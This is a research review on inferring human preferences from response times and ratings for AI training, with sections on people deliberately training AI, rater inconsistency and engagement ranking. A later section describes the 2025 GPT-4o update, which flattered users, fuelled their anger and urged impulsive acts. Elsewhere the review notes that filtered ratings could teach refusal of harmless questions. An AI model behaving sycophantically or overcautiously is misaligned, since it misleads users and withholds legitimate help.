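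In their simulations, more data kept reducing the error of their method after the choice-only method had stopped improving. They also tested their method on real response times from 98 people, who made 13,793 choices between a smaller immediate reward and a larger later one. They tried to estimate how much the average person cared about the size of the reward relative to the delay. With 5,000 anonymous choices, the similarity between their estimate and the target was 0.998, where 1 is a perfect match. The choice-only method levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994.

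This is useful evidence because the response times came from people, but the improvement is small. If we draw each estimate as an arrow, the one that uses response times points about 4 degrees away from the target, and the choice-only one points 6 or 7 degrees away. The researchers also had to estimate the target, which they did by fitting a choice-only model to each participant and averaging the results.

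The method assumes everyone has the same b. It also treats the average strength of preference as the right goal, which is a moral assumption as well as a statistical one. In the example with answers A and B, a majority vote would choose A, and someone who thinks each rater should count equally might prefer that.

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, study the related problem of predicting a new person's preferences from a few examples without retraining the reward model. They prove that a simple transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, will be wrong about some people if it is given only their choices, even with unlimited examples. Adding response times removes this error under the drift-diffusion model, and improved predictions in experiments on simulated and human decisions. The proof covers a transformer with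 a single simplified layer, so it doesn't show that larger models must fail. The method also assumes fixed boundaries.

### Would these methods work for cooperative choices?

No one has tested any of these methods on public goods games or on measured response times for chatbot answers. Echenique and colleagues note that standard datasets for training language models don't yet record response times. But we can use the drift-diffusion model to work out what would go wrong if cooperative choices violated the methods' assumptions.

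Time limits cause a problem because they change b. For someone whose v stays at −1, the ratio of average choice to average time is −1 when b = 1 and −2 when b = 0.5. A developer who pooled hurried and unhurried data without correcting for b would wrongly conclude that hurry had doubled the strength of the preference, or, using a choice-only model, that hurry had halved it.

In principle the two errors cancel, so a developer could recover the same preference from both people. Choices give 2bv and the ratio gives v/b, so multiplying them and dividing by two gives v². This is (−1 × −2)/2 = 1 for the hurried person and (−2 × −1)/2 = 1 for the unhurried person. In practice, a strict deadline cuts off slow responses and a forced delay hides when people decided. For this reason, Chen and Krajbich didn't fit their model to the choices made under time rules.

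Boundaries may also differ between selfish and generous people. In Chen and Krajbich's individual estimates, the distance between the boundaries averaged 3.36 for people who became more selfish under pressure and 4.20 for those who became more generous. If two people had equally strong preferences but differed in caution by that much, the ratio would make the selfish person's preference look about 25% stronger. A method that assumes a common b could then give selfish choices too much influence. Ranking choices within each person avoids comparing people, but it requires several decisions per person, and most cooperation experiments collect only one.

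Reading time creates another bias. Suppose someone strongly prefers one option, with v = 2 and b = 1, and needs 0.48 units of time to decide. If reading takes another 0.48 units and the developer doesn't subtract it, the ratio falls from 2 to 1 and the preference looks half as strong. Sawarni and colleagues show that their method is fairly robust to small errors in non-decision time, but they warn that non-decision time may vary with the text. A rater who reads two long answers could seem indifferent just because reading took longer. The same could happen to a player who is slow to enter a contribution.

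If a rater answers the phone halfway through a choice, the delay can add several minutes to an average response time. In ResponseRank, the same interruption can at most move that choice to the bottom of the rater's list. The method for anonymous raters gives the interrupted choice a weight near zero, but an accidental click after 0.05 units of time would get a weight of 19, more than 100 times that of a choice made after 1 unit. Developers would have to remove impossibly fast responses first, and the cutoff they choose could affect the result.

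The hardest problem for cooperation is that a habit can look like a strong preference. The person in the earlier example leans towards keeping, with v = −1, but has a habit of giving. When hurried, they give 79% of the time and take only 0.11 units of time on average. The difference between their shares of giving and keeping is 0.58, and dividing it by the average time gives about 5.3. Even if the developer knows that b is 0.5, the estimate is v = 2.65, a strong preference for giving, although the person actually prefers keeping.

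Recording times has made the mistake worse in this case, because a choice-only model would have estimated v at about 1.3. With b = 1, the ratio for the same person is about −0.5, which is in the right direction but half the true strength. All of the training methods described here use speed as a measure of strength of preference, so none can detect such a habit without further information.

A developer could get that information by giving some people more time to answer the same kind of question. At b = 1, someone who really had v = 2.65 would give more than 99% of the time, while the person with the habit would give 29% of the time. Games with different costs of giving would also help, since a change in cost should alter v more than a habit. Both checks need several choices from each person.

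They also rely on the model's assumption that v stays the same while someone thinks. In the model, a person with unlimited time always chooses the option that v favours, so Chen and Krajbich define that option as the person's preference. But reflection can also bring up new considerations, such as what the other players are likely to do or whether giving would be fair. In that case v changes, and a developer can't tell from response times whether to learn from the preference people had before they thought of those considerations or the one they had afterwards.

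## Experiments in which people know they are training an AI

People may choose differently when they know an AI will learn from their choices. In the experiments so far, players' choices affected only their own earnings and those of a few other people. A choice used as training data may also affect how the AI later treats many people, so a player may choose what they want the AI to learn, even if they would have chosen differently for themselves.

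### Paying to teach fairness

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, studied how people who knew they were training an AI played the ultimatum game, in which both players get nothing if one rejects the other's proposed split. In the first experiment, 110 people trained an AI and 103 were in a control group. Everyone responded to 24 offers to split $10, half from an AI and half from other people. The participant's share ranged from $1 to $6, and the researchers classed shares of $3 or less as unfair.

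People in the training group knew that their answers would train an AI and that they would face this AI in a follow-up session. A webcam icon and a caption reminded them in every round. The control group also expected a follow-up session but heard nothing about training.

Participants had very little money at stake. The researchers picked one round at random and paid 5% of what the participant had earned in it, so rejecting a $3 offer cost at most 15 cents. If each amount came up equally often, rejecting every unfair offer instead of accepting everything would lower a participant's average payment from 17.5 cents to 12.5 cents.

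The training group rejected more unfair offers than the control group (p = 0.01), and the groups did not detectably differ on fair offers. The paper shows acceptance rates for each offer only in graphs, but its test statistics imply a difference of about 0.36 standard deviations on unfair offers.

Selfish people could have done this too, because an AI that had learned to make fair offers would pay them more in the follow-up session, where the bonus rose to 15% of earnings. The second experiment therefore added a group of 107 people who knew that only other participants would encounter the AI they trained. Another 127 people trained an AI that they would encounter themselves, and 101 were in the control group.

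Both training groups rejected more unfair offers than the control group, by roughly 0.6 standard deviations among people training for themselves and 0.7 among people training for others. If people were only investing in their own future earnings, those training for others should have behaved like the control group. The two training groups did not differ significantly, although the data can't rule out a gap of 0.2 or 0.3 standard deviations.

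Treiman and colleagues point out that people training an AI for others may have hoped that others were doing the same for them. Running the experiment without a follow-up session would test that. They also cite evidence that people accept more unfair offers when more money is at stake, so people willing to give up five cents may not be willing to give up five dollars.

Participants did not know how the AI would learn from them. Someone who rejected an offer of $2 may have pictured an AI that would learn to offer more, or one that would copy them and turn down low offers itself. Treiman and colleagues expect people would choose differently if they knew the AI's goal, and might reject more offers if they thought it was trying to maximise its own earnings.

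### After the training ends

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments, and the shift towards rejecting unfair offers appeared in all of them. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. Some of the designs match those of the 2023 paper, so the two papers do not provide seven independent confirmations.

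One of the five experiments tested whether people rejected more offers because the webcam icon made them feel watched. GovTech's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us* reports that people training the AI still gave up money to make it fairer when the researchers removed the icon. A demand effect is still possible, because telling people that an AI will learn from their answers may itself suggest that the researchers hope for good behaviour.

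Participants played again in a second session two or three days later, after the researchers had told them explicitly that they were no longer training an AI. Those who had trained one before kept to their new pattern of choices, even though the first session had taken only about five minutes.

Treiman and colleagues conclude that the new behaviour had become a habit. Other possible explanations are that people wanted to be consistent with their earlier choices, or that they had come to see low offers as less acceptable. *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning* gives some support to the last idea. It measured how people responded to unequal offers before and after they learned another person's preferences, and reports that people can acquire a dislike of inequality this way. Someone who spends 24 rounds considering what an AI should learn might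 similarly persuade themselves that low offers are less acceptable.

Whatever the explanation, a developer can't recover people's ordinary behaviour just by telling them that training is over. The developer would need choices the same people made before hearing about the training, or choices from people who had never trained an AI. If the behaviour became a habit, even a fast choice could reflect a rule someone adopted a few days earlier to train the AI.

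### Is the change intuitive or deliberate?

*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) investigates what kind of thinking produces the extra rejections. In three experiments, participants again decided whether to accept offers, but this time the AI would learn to respond to proposals, which either the participants themselves or other people would make in the follow-up session.

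This reversal changes which choice earns the participant more. Suppose a participant is offered $2 out of $10. If they accept, the AI learns that $2 is acceptable, and if they reject, it learns to insist on an even split. The table shows what the participant would earn in total from one round now and one round later.

| What the AI does later | Participant accepts $2 now | Participant rejects $2 now |
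|---|---|---|
| **Makes offers to the participant (2023 design)** | $2 + $2 = $4 | $0 + $5 = $5 |
| **Responds to the participant's offers (2025 design)** | $2 + $8 = $10 | $0 + $5 = $5 |

When the AI will make the offers, a calculating participant has a selfish reason to reject. When the AI will respond to offers, that participant should accept, because accepting earns money now and trains the AI to accept low offers later. If other people will make the proposals, the participant gains nothing later but still earns more now by accepting.

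Participants training the AI nevertheless rejected unfair offers. Treiman and colleagues took this to suggest that people rely more on intuition when training an AI, since deliberation would have led them to accept the offers.

The design is good evidence that these participants weren't maximising their own money, but much weaker evidence that they weren't deliberating. Someone could think carefully, decide that an AI should refuse to be exploited, and reject the offer to teach it to do so. That person would reject in both the 2023 and 2025 designs, and so would someone who felt insulted. Only someone calculating their own earnings would choose differently in the two designs. A participant might also deliberate and still fail to see that they would benefit later from an AI that accepts low offers.

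An intuitive account also has to explain why hearing about the AI makes people reject more offers, since people in a control group dislike low offers too. When the 2024 paper came out, Kool suggested that the experiment may have brought out people's natural tendency to reject unfair offers without thinking much about the consequences, according to Washington University in St. Louis. The researchers had not asked participants about their motives.

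### What other experiments imply about rejection

Some evidence links rejecting unfair offers to intuition. *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers* explains that an unfair offer provokes a bad feeling that makes people want to reject it. The study found that people who score higher on cognitive reflection, the tendency to check a tempting first answer, are more likely to accept. Capraro's meta-analysis found that promoting intuition increases rejections of low offers.

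But the link seems to depend on how unfair the offer is. In *Fast to Forgive, Slow to Retaliate*, Ferguson, Maltby and colleagues (2014) made people wait 1, 2, 8 or 15 seconds before responding to an offer. People quickly rejected severely unfair splits (90:10) and quickly accepted mildly unfair ones (60:40), but tended to reject the mildly unfair ones after a longer delay.

In the experiments of Treiman and colleagues, a $4 offer is a 60:40 split. In the second experiment of the 2023 paper, people training an AI rejected more $4 offers than the control group did, even though the researchers had classed $4 as fair. If Ferguson and colleagues' pattern applies here, those extra rejections look more like deliberation than intuition, while extra rejections of $1 could be either. But the evidence is thin, because the first experiment found no difference at $4 and a forced delay doesn't guarantee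 that people think harder.

A newer study by the same team also makes it less likely that the reaction is purely automatic. In the first experiment of *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), the researchers varied whether participants could choose to take part in AI training and whether they could read about how their data would train an AI for future participants. Most people agreed to the training, and most didn't read the information. Those who agreed without reading it behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers.

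People who agreed without reading the notice didn't change their behaviour, which fits better with the idea that people have to consider what their choices are for than with the idea that a mere mention of AI training triggers a fairness reflex. But participants chose whether to read the notice, and those who did may already have cared more about fairness. The second experiment compared brief and detailed notices, but people spent about as long reading either kind and changed their behaviour to a similar degree, so it doesn't settle whether reading causes the change.

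### What time limits and response times would add

None of this work separates fast choices from slow ones. In the 2023 experiments, Treiman and colleagues gave participants unlimited time to choose and did not analyse response times. The abstract of the 2025 paper describes inferring intuition from choices and mentions neither deadlines nor response times. *Opting In?* measured how long people spent reading the notice, which is different from how long they took to choose.

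A direct test would randomly assign people to be told about the training or not, and to decide with or without a time limit. Suppose that, without a limit, 50% of uninformed people and 65% of informed people reject an offer of $2. A deadline should shrink this 15-point gap if the informed people are deliberately teaching a norm, because they would have less time to think about the AI, but not if they are acting on intuition. Since a deadline might raise or lower rejections in both groups, the researchers would have to compare the gap with and without one.

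Response times alone would be harder to interpret, because a quick rejection may only mean that the person found the offer easy to refuse. The drift-diffusion model could help if each person made enough choices. A wish to teach fairness should change the drift, by making rejection more valuable, while a stronger impulse to reject should move the starting point. The procedure would also have to change, because participants in the 2023 experiments saw each offer for two seconds before they could answer, and a timer that started when the buttons appeared would miss the fastest reactions.

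### A choice for oneself or a rule for the AI

However people think when they train an AI, their choices are harder for a developer to interpret if they know about the training. If someone who doesn't know about it rejects $2, the rejection shows what that person does with a $2 offer. A rejection from someone who knows looks identical in the data, but that person may be acting on the same preference or setting a policy for the AI that they wouldn't follow in private.

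Suppose that 40% of people who haven't read the notice about AI training reject an offer of $2, compared with 60% of those who have. A reward model trained only on the first group would score accepting 0.41 points above rejecting, and one trained only on the second would score rejecting higher by the same amount. If a quarter of the people in a pooled dataset have read the notice, 45% of the choices are rejections and the model would score accepting higher. If three quarters have read it, 55% are rejections and the model would score rejecting higher. Making the link to the notice clearer could therefore reverse what the AI learns, because more people would read it.

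Developers can't always avoid this by not telling people about the training. Treiman and colleagues note that privacy regulations increasingly require organisations to disclose AI training and obtain consent. Developers can at least record what each person was shown and whether they read it, then check whether people who read it choose differently from those who didn't.

Which choices are more useful depends on what the AI is for. GovTech reports an example from Treiman about self-driving cars. People who knew they were training one might drive unusually carefully, but in St. Louis, where drivers often run short yellow lights, a car that drove perfectly might be more dangerous. An AI that has to predict other drivers needs data on how they actually drive. For an AI that divides money between strangers, the standard people want it to follow may matter more than how they respond to a low offer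 when they aren't training an AI.

People who know they are training an AI don't always teach it to be kind. In 2016, Twitter users deliberately taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to write racist, sexist and antisemitic posts, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. People may also stop supplying data or change what they create, so a developer may have to account for missing data as well as altered choices. Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues (2024) study this possibility among contributors to the photo site Unsplash in *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data*.

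The ultimatum-game evidence comes from one research group, and Treiman and colleagues caution that people might not behave the same way in a public goods game. In that game, someone training an AI could contribute more to teach it to cooperate, or less to teach it not to be exploited. An experimenter could separate people's personal choices from the policies they want the AI to learn by asking each person for two decisions, one that determines their own pay but isn't used to train the AI, and another that trains the AI but doesn't affect their pay. The second decision would cost them nothing, so a fair comparison would also need a version in which teaching the AI costs as much as the personal choice.

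## How quick answers, considered judgements and stated priorities differ in data for AI

The simplest way to compare someone's quick and considered answers is to ask for both. Researchers have also compared people's answers on different days, their ratings with the priorities they state, and what they click on with what they say they want to see. These studies cover estimates, moral choices, chatbot answers and social media posts, but hardly any such data concerns cooperation with money at stake. The studies can't show whether reflection makes people more generous, but they show problems that a developer would also face when learning from cooperative choices.

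### One question, three time limits

Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, wanted to reduce the time needed to collect considered judgements. An AI that recommends lectures should ideally learn from students who have checked the facts in them, but checking can take hours, while a first impression takes about 30 seconds. They proposed collecting many fast judgements and a few slow ones, then training a model to predict the missing slow ones.

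Volunteers could do two tasks on a website built for the study. In the estimation task, they gave the probability that one quantity was smaller than another, for example, that the driving distance from London to Amsterdam is less than 371 miles. They weren't allowed to look anything up. In the political task, they gave the probability that a public statement was true, and they could search the web.

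Each person answered every question three times. In the estimation task, they had 15 seconds for a first answer, another 60 seconds to change it and then another 180. For political claims, the three periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. Evans and colleagues collected 18,577 estimation judgements from 619 people and 7,974 political judgements from 594 people.

First answers were often 50%, and people moved towards 0% or 100% when they had more time. People who were confident at first were less likely to change their answers. Slow answers were more accurate on average, but the improvement was smaller than the researchers had hoped.

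The researchers then hid most of the slow answers and trained models to predict slow answers in a separate test set. They measured the mean squared error, so a model that predicted 70% when the person said 90% had an error of 0.2², or 0.04. The table shows the results for a regression that pooled everyone's answers to the same question. This method did best when all the slow answers in the training data were available.

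| Task and method | All slow answers available | About 10% available | About 3% available |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Estimation, regression** | 0.098 | 0.107 | 0.114 |
| **Estimation, always predicting 50%** | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.138 |
| **Political claims, regression** | 0.123 | 0.126 | 0.127 |
| **Political claims, always predicting 50%** | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.137 |

In the estimation task, the regression beat a constant guess of 50% by 0.040 with all the slow answers and by 0.024, or 60% as much, with about 3% of them. The researchers didn't test the regression on the few slow answers alone, so we can't tell how much the fast answers helped. They also usually removed the person's own fast answer to each test question. The errors therefore mostly measure how well other people's answers predict someone's considered judgement, not how well that person's first reaction does.

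Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was poorly suited to testing models. Fast and slow answers were too similar for a model to learn much about the effect of extra time. Differences between people were hard to distinguish from noise, partly because half the participants answered five questions or fewer. Each task also had fewer than 2,500 questions, too few for the models of the time to learn to predict from the wording which questions people would find hard.

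The procedure may have made the quick and slow answers more similar. People could leave an earlier answer unchanged and move on early, so a "slow" answer to a very easy or hopeless question might take less than 30 seconds. Evans and colleagues recommended collecting more answers from each person and using tasks in which each bit of extra work improves the answer a little. They also suggested asking for opinions as well as facts. They had tried this by asking researchers how useful machine learning papers were for their own work, but too few volunteers took part.

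In the table of speed by kind of response, this study counts as a comparison of fast and slow stated judgements. It fits only loosely, because people were judging facts rather than what is right or preferable. Developers also have a reason to prefer the slow answers to these factual questions, because those answers are measurably closer to the truth. There is no such check for how much someone ought to contribute to a common project.

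### Considered answers that change from day to day

People who train models to predict considered judgements hope that those judgements stay the same over time. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Moral Change or Noise?* with choices about which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They described each patient by eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, drinking habits and past violent crimes.

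Participants could complete up to five sessions over about two weeks, making 60 choices in each. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features in a new order each time to make the repeats harder to recognise. The researchers analysed data from the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less consistent when more features conflicted.

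This instability limits how well any model can predict people's choices. If someone picks patient A 80% of the time, a model that always predicts A will be wrong 20% of the time. No model can do better without information about what changes the person's mind from one occasion to the next.

Slower answers were slightly less stable. Stability was about 8 percentage points lower at the slow end of a person's range of response times than at the fast end, even after the researchers adjusted for how difficult the comparison seemed to be for that person. Someone who answers slowly because they are torn may choose the other patient the next day. A developer who keeps only the slow answers because they look more considered could end up with the least stable ones.

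Keswani and colleagues also trained models to predict the choices. They compared people whose answers and apparent decision rules were both stable with people whose answers and rules were both unstable. When each person had their own model, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. The gap was 5 points when they trained one language model, GPT-2, on everyone's choices, but that model did worse for everyone.

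Some people changed in a consistent direction, relying on fewer features in later sessions. They may have been tired and ignoring things they cared about, in which case a developer should prefer their earlier choices. Or they may have worked out what mattered most to them, in which case the later choices are better. The choices look the same either way, so Keswani and colleagues argue that developers need to collect people's reasons too.

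The study collected stated judgements about hypothetical patients and mainly compares judgements of the same kind made on different days. Its comparison of fast and slow answers is only correlational, because participants chose their own pace. They were members of the public, and doctors who allocate real kidneys might be more consistent.

### Ratings that people make up on the spot

People in the kidney study at least had to weigh serious considerations, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that some of the feedback used to train AI doesn't record a preference at all. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions they have no opinion on, often to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. These answers are called non-attitudes. People also form preferences while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. These constructed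 preferences partly reflect what the person cares about, but a different wording might produce a different answer.

The researchers looked for both in PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which people chatted with AI models and scored the models' answers from 1 to 100. Some people had scored the same or nearly the same exchange more than once. Of 683 pairs of these repeated scores, 136 (20%) differed by at least 15 points. One person gave a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

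In 44 of the inconsistent pairs, exactly the same prompt and answer appeared both times. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these pairs as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They had selected the 44 pairs for being inconsistent, and the classification depended on their reading of each case, so these counts don't show that most feedback consists of non-attitudes.

An appendix gives a much higher rate of inconsistency, about 55% of 43,933 pairs. PRISM contains roughly that many pairs of different models' answers to the same prompt, so the larger analysis may have counted people as inconsistent when they only thought one answer was better than another, which makes the 20% figure safer to rely on.

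In the other dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI would be, from 0 to 100. The researchers picked out requests that meant the same thing in different words. In 281 comparisons, one person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another with the same meaning. People may have been reacting to the wording, but nobody rated an identical request twice, so some of the differences could be ordinary fluctuation.

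When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out the more inconsistent raters, the majority vote on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6% of requests. For each request, they repeatedly drew five raters from the whole group, then from the more consistent half, and then from the less consistent half. They used a rating of 50 as the dividing line. Compared with the whole group's votes, labels flipped for 17 requests with the more consistent half and for 11 with the less consistent half.

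Some borderline labels would probably also flip if the researchers kept a random half of the raters. Comparing their results with those from random halves would show how many of the flips are related to consistency.

The measure of inconsistency is also open to question. It compares how much someone's ratings vary within a topic, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across random sets of requests. Suppose one person rates every request about self-harm 90, while another gives 90 to a request for methods and 10 to a question about how to support a friend. The second person would score as less consistent, even though they may have read the requests more carefully.

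People in the more consistent half rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that inconsistency makes harm ratings more lenient, but it could also mean that the consistent group judged requests by topic. In that case, a developer who filtered out the less consistent half might train an AI to refuse harmless questions. The researchers say it is still unknown whether filtering would improve a reward model.

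Both datasets consist of stated judgements. The researchers compare repeated or similar judgements from the same people. They suggest that time pressure encourages snap judgements, but they didn't analyse response times, so we don't know whether giving raters more time would make their scores more consistent.

### Stated priorities and rewarded answers

Developers could try to avoid noisy ratings by asking people directly what they want from an AI. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used the PRISM dataset to test whether people reward the qualities they say they value. Before chatting, participants rated the importance of qualities such as factual accuracy, safety and creativity from 0 to 100. They then scored up to four models' answers to the same prompt. The analysis covered 1,396 people and 29,347 answers from 21 models.

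Length had the strongest association with the scores of any feature the researchers measured, although the survey had no question about it. An answer that was one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher, after adjustment for other features and for the model that generated it. Lists and headings were associated with scores 1.9 points higher, and refusals or disclaimers with scores 2.1 points lower. These associations don't prove that padding an answer would raise its score.

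Whether people rewarded the qualities they had called important depended on how the researchers measured those qualities. The researchers first used features of the text, such as counting cautious phrases to measure safety. People who gave a quality high priority were no more likely, on average, to reward the corresponding text feature.

The researchers then measured each quality by how other participants had perceived the model that wrote the answer. This time, people's priorities matched their scores. For example, people who said creativity was important tended to give higher scores to models that others found creative. When the analysis included both measures, a stated priority one standard deviation higher added an average of 0.85 rating points to the quality's weight under the perception measure and nothing under the text measure.

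The poor match with the text features is weak evidence that people don't know what they want. Counting cautious phrases, for example, is a bad way to measure safety, since the count had almost no relationship to how safe people found the answers. The better match is also hard to interpret, because models that people rated highly on one quality tended to be rated highly on the others, which makes it hard to isolate a taste for any one of them. Chen and colleagues checked for this problem by pairing each priority with the wrong quality, and the match disappeared.

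Participants also perceived longer answers as more factual and informative. Someone who values facts might therefore give longer answers higher scores. A reward model trained on those scores could learn to do the same, whether or not the longer answers contain more facts.

The researchers learned more about length from what people wrote about particular conversations. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight when they scored later ones. Software detected requests for shorter answers from only 7% of participants and requests for longer answers from 24%, but it missed most indirect requests.

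Chen and colleagues then tested whether any of this helped predict which of two answers a person would score higher. A model trained on everyone's scores, with no information about the individual, predicted this correctly for 65.8% of pairs.

| Change to the model | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| **Add stated priorities, matched to text features** | −0.23 |
| **Add stated priorities, matched to other people's perceptions** | 0.02 |
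| **Add the person's written feedback from other conversations** | 0.13 |
| **Use a more flexible model, with no personal information** | 1.11 |

For every 1,000 pairs, written feedback would correct about one prediction and the more flexible model about 11. People still differed consistently in how much they rewarded length, but half of them had six conversations or fewer, too few to estimate any one person's taste. Weights estimated separately from two halves of each person's conversations had an average correlation of only 0.02. A developer who wants to personalise an AI may need far more data from each user. The answers came from 2023 models with a cap on length, and people may reward length less when models can write pages.

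The priorities and the scores are both stated judgements, because raters had nothing at stake, though Chen and colleagues call the scores revealed preferences, the economists' term for what people's choices show about what they want. The gap they found is between a general statement and a reaction to a particular answer. They didn't compare fast and slow responses, and the gap could arise even if people spent equally long on both.

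### Thumbs-up feedback and the 2025 GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how feedback from users may have made ChatGPT worse. On 25 April 2025, the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the chatbot's models. The new version was more sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

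ChatGPT users can click thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer, and the update added these clicks as a reward signal. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

A made-up example shows how adding a useful signal can have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while a signal based on users' clicks scores the flattering answer 1.5 points higher. If the clicks have a weight of 20% and the main signal 80%, the frank answer wins by

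0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.5 points.

At equal weights, the flattering answer wins by 0.25 points. The two answers tie when clicks have a weight of 40%, and the flattering answer wins at any higher weight. Only the weighting changes between these cases, not the signals themselves. Clicks may still be useful for detecting answers that have gone badly wrong.

OpenAI's checks before the release didn't stop the update. The model did well on the standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy at that stage. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would give more weight to such hands-on testing.

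In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Measuring long-term satisfaction is different from asking for a slower judgement, because someone can think hard about a piece of advice and approve of it, then discover a month later that it was bad.

Neither statement proves that the thumbs-up data caused the problem. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and said several changes may have contributed, including updates to the chatbot's memory of past conversations. To isolate the effect of the thumbs-up data, the company would have to train the same model with and without it, and it reported no such comparison.

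A thumbs-up is a stated judgement and probably a fast one, though the company gave no response times. The testers also stated their judgements, but after much longer use. They were specialists who knew how the company wanted the model to behave, and they judged the model as a whole rather than one reply. Their disagreement with users could therefore come from their expertise or from judging the whole model, not only from the extra time.

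### Engagement and what users say they want to see

Social media companies have long trained their ranking systems on what people do, such as clicking, replying and watching. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the results with what users say they want. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking system would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed.

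Participants then saw the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The researchers used the recent tweets as a baseline to separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of people's decisions about whom to follow.

People valued the ranked tweets slightly more than the recent ones overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they valued the ranked political tweets less than the recent political ones (by 0.18). The ranking system also selected tweets that expressed more anger (by 0.47) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (by 0.24). Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with this ranking than with a chronological feed.

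The researchers also simulated a feed based on stated preferences, using the ten tweets that each person said they valued most out of about twenty. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than the ones Twitter selected. But most of the improvement came from removing tweets by political opponents and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. The share of tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same.

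Considered judgements may not be kinder than quick ones. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with a Facebook study by Agan and co-authors, which defined groups by race or religion. In that study, ranking by engagement increased how much people saw from their own group, and ranking by stated preferences reduced it. People may favour their own race or religion mainly by reflex, but favour their own political side both by reflex and deliberately.

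The simulation could choose from only about twenty tweets, half of which had been selected by engagement. Users might welcome polite tweets from the other side if the pool contained more of them. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more from their own side.

This study comes closest to comparing a fast choice with a slow statement, the opposite corners of the speed-and-kind table. But clicking on a tweet takes time and attention, not money, and engagement isn't always fast, since Twitter's system also counted writing a reply or staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. The researchers didn't measure how long people took to answer the survey, and the ranking was based on predictions of engagement, which can be wrong. The gap could therefore come from speed, the kind of response or bad predictions.

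People also engage with posts for reasons other than wanting to see more of them. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues surveyed 715 users of X (formerly Twitter) about 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism, and compared the answers with the posts in each person's feeds for *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026). X was more likely to promote posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them, because people were more likely to engage with content they disagreed with.

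An angry reply can teach a ranking system the opposite of what the person wants. A developer who treats every message to a chatbot as a sign of approval could make the same mistake. Researchers built a browser extension that reorders a feed by the user's stated values, but Stanford HAI reports that they worry it could just echo people's existing tastes. The stated-preference feed that Milli and colleagues simulated had a similar weakness, because it removed attacks on the reader's own side and left those on opponents.

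## How language models cooperate when they reason longer or learn from human choices

Language models can play the same games as people, and a developer can easily change how much a model writes before it chooses. In chain-of-thought prompting, the developer asks the model to write out intermediate steps first. Developers train reasoning models to do this without being asked. Several research groups have tested whether longer reasoning makes models more selfish, as the social heuristics hypothesis predicts for people in one-shot games.

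### Less cooperation in one-shot games

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o play a public goods game with the same rate of return as the $4 game. Each of four players had 100 points and could contribute all or none. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 games. When it had to write five or six reasoning steps first, it cooperated about 60% less often, and with 15 steps it cooperated in 33% of games. Asking the model to reflect on its first answer and respond again lowered cooperation by a similar amount.

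The model stayed the same throughout, so the extra steps must have caused the change. But their content may matter more than their number. In one five-step example, GPT-4o's last step was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest", although the prompt hadn't told it to maximise its own points. Keeping the points follows from that goal. The request to reflect may also have produced a demand effect by implying that the first answer was wrong.

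Li and Shirado then compared reasoning models with similar models from the same developers, again in 100 games each.

| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Cooperated in public goods game | Cooperated in prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o → o1** | 96 → 20 | 95 → 16 |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking** | 100 → 2 | 96 → 3 |
| **DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1** | 23 → 0 | 3 → 0 |
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on** | 99 → 93 | 100 → 96 |

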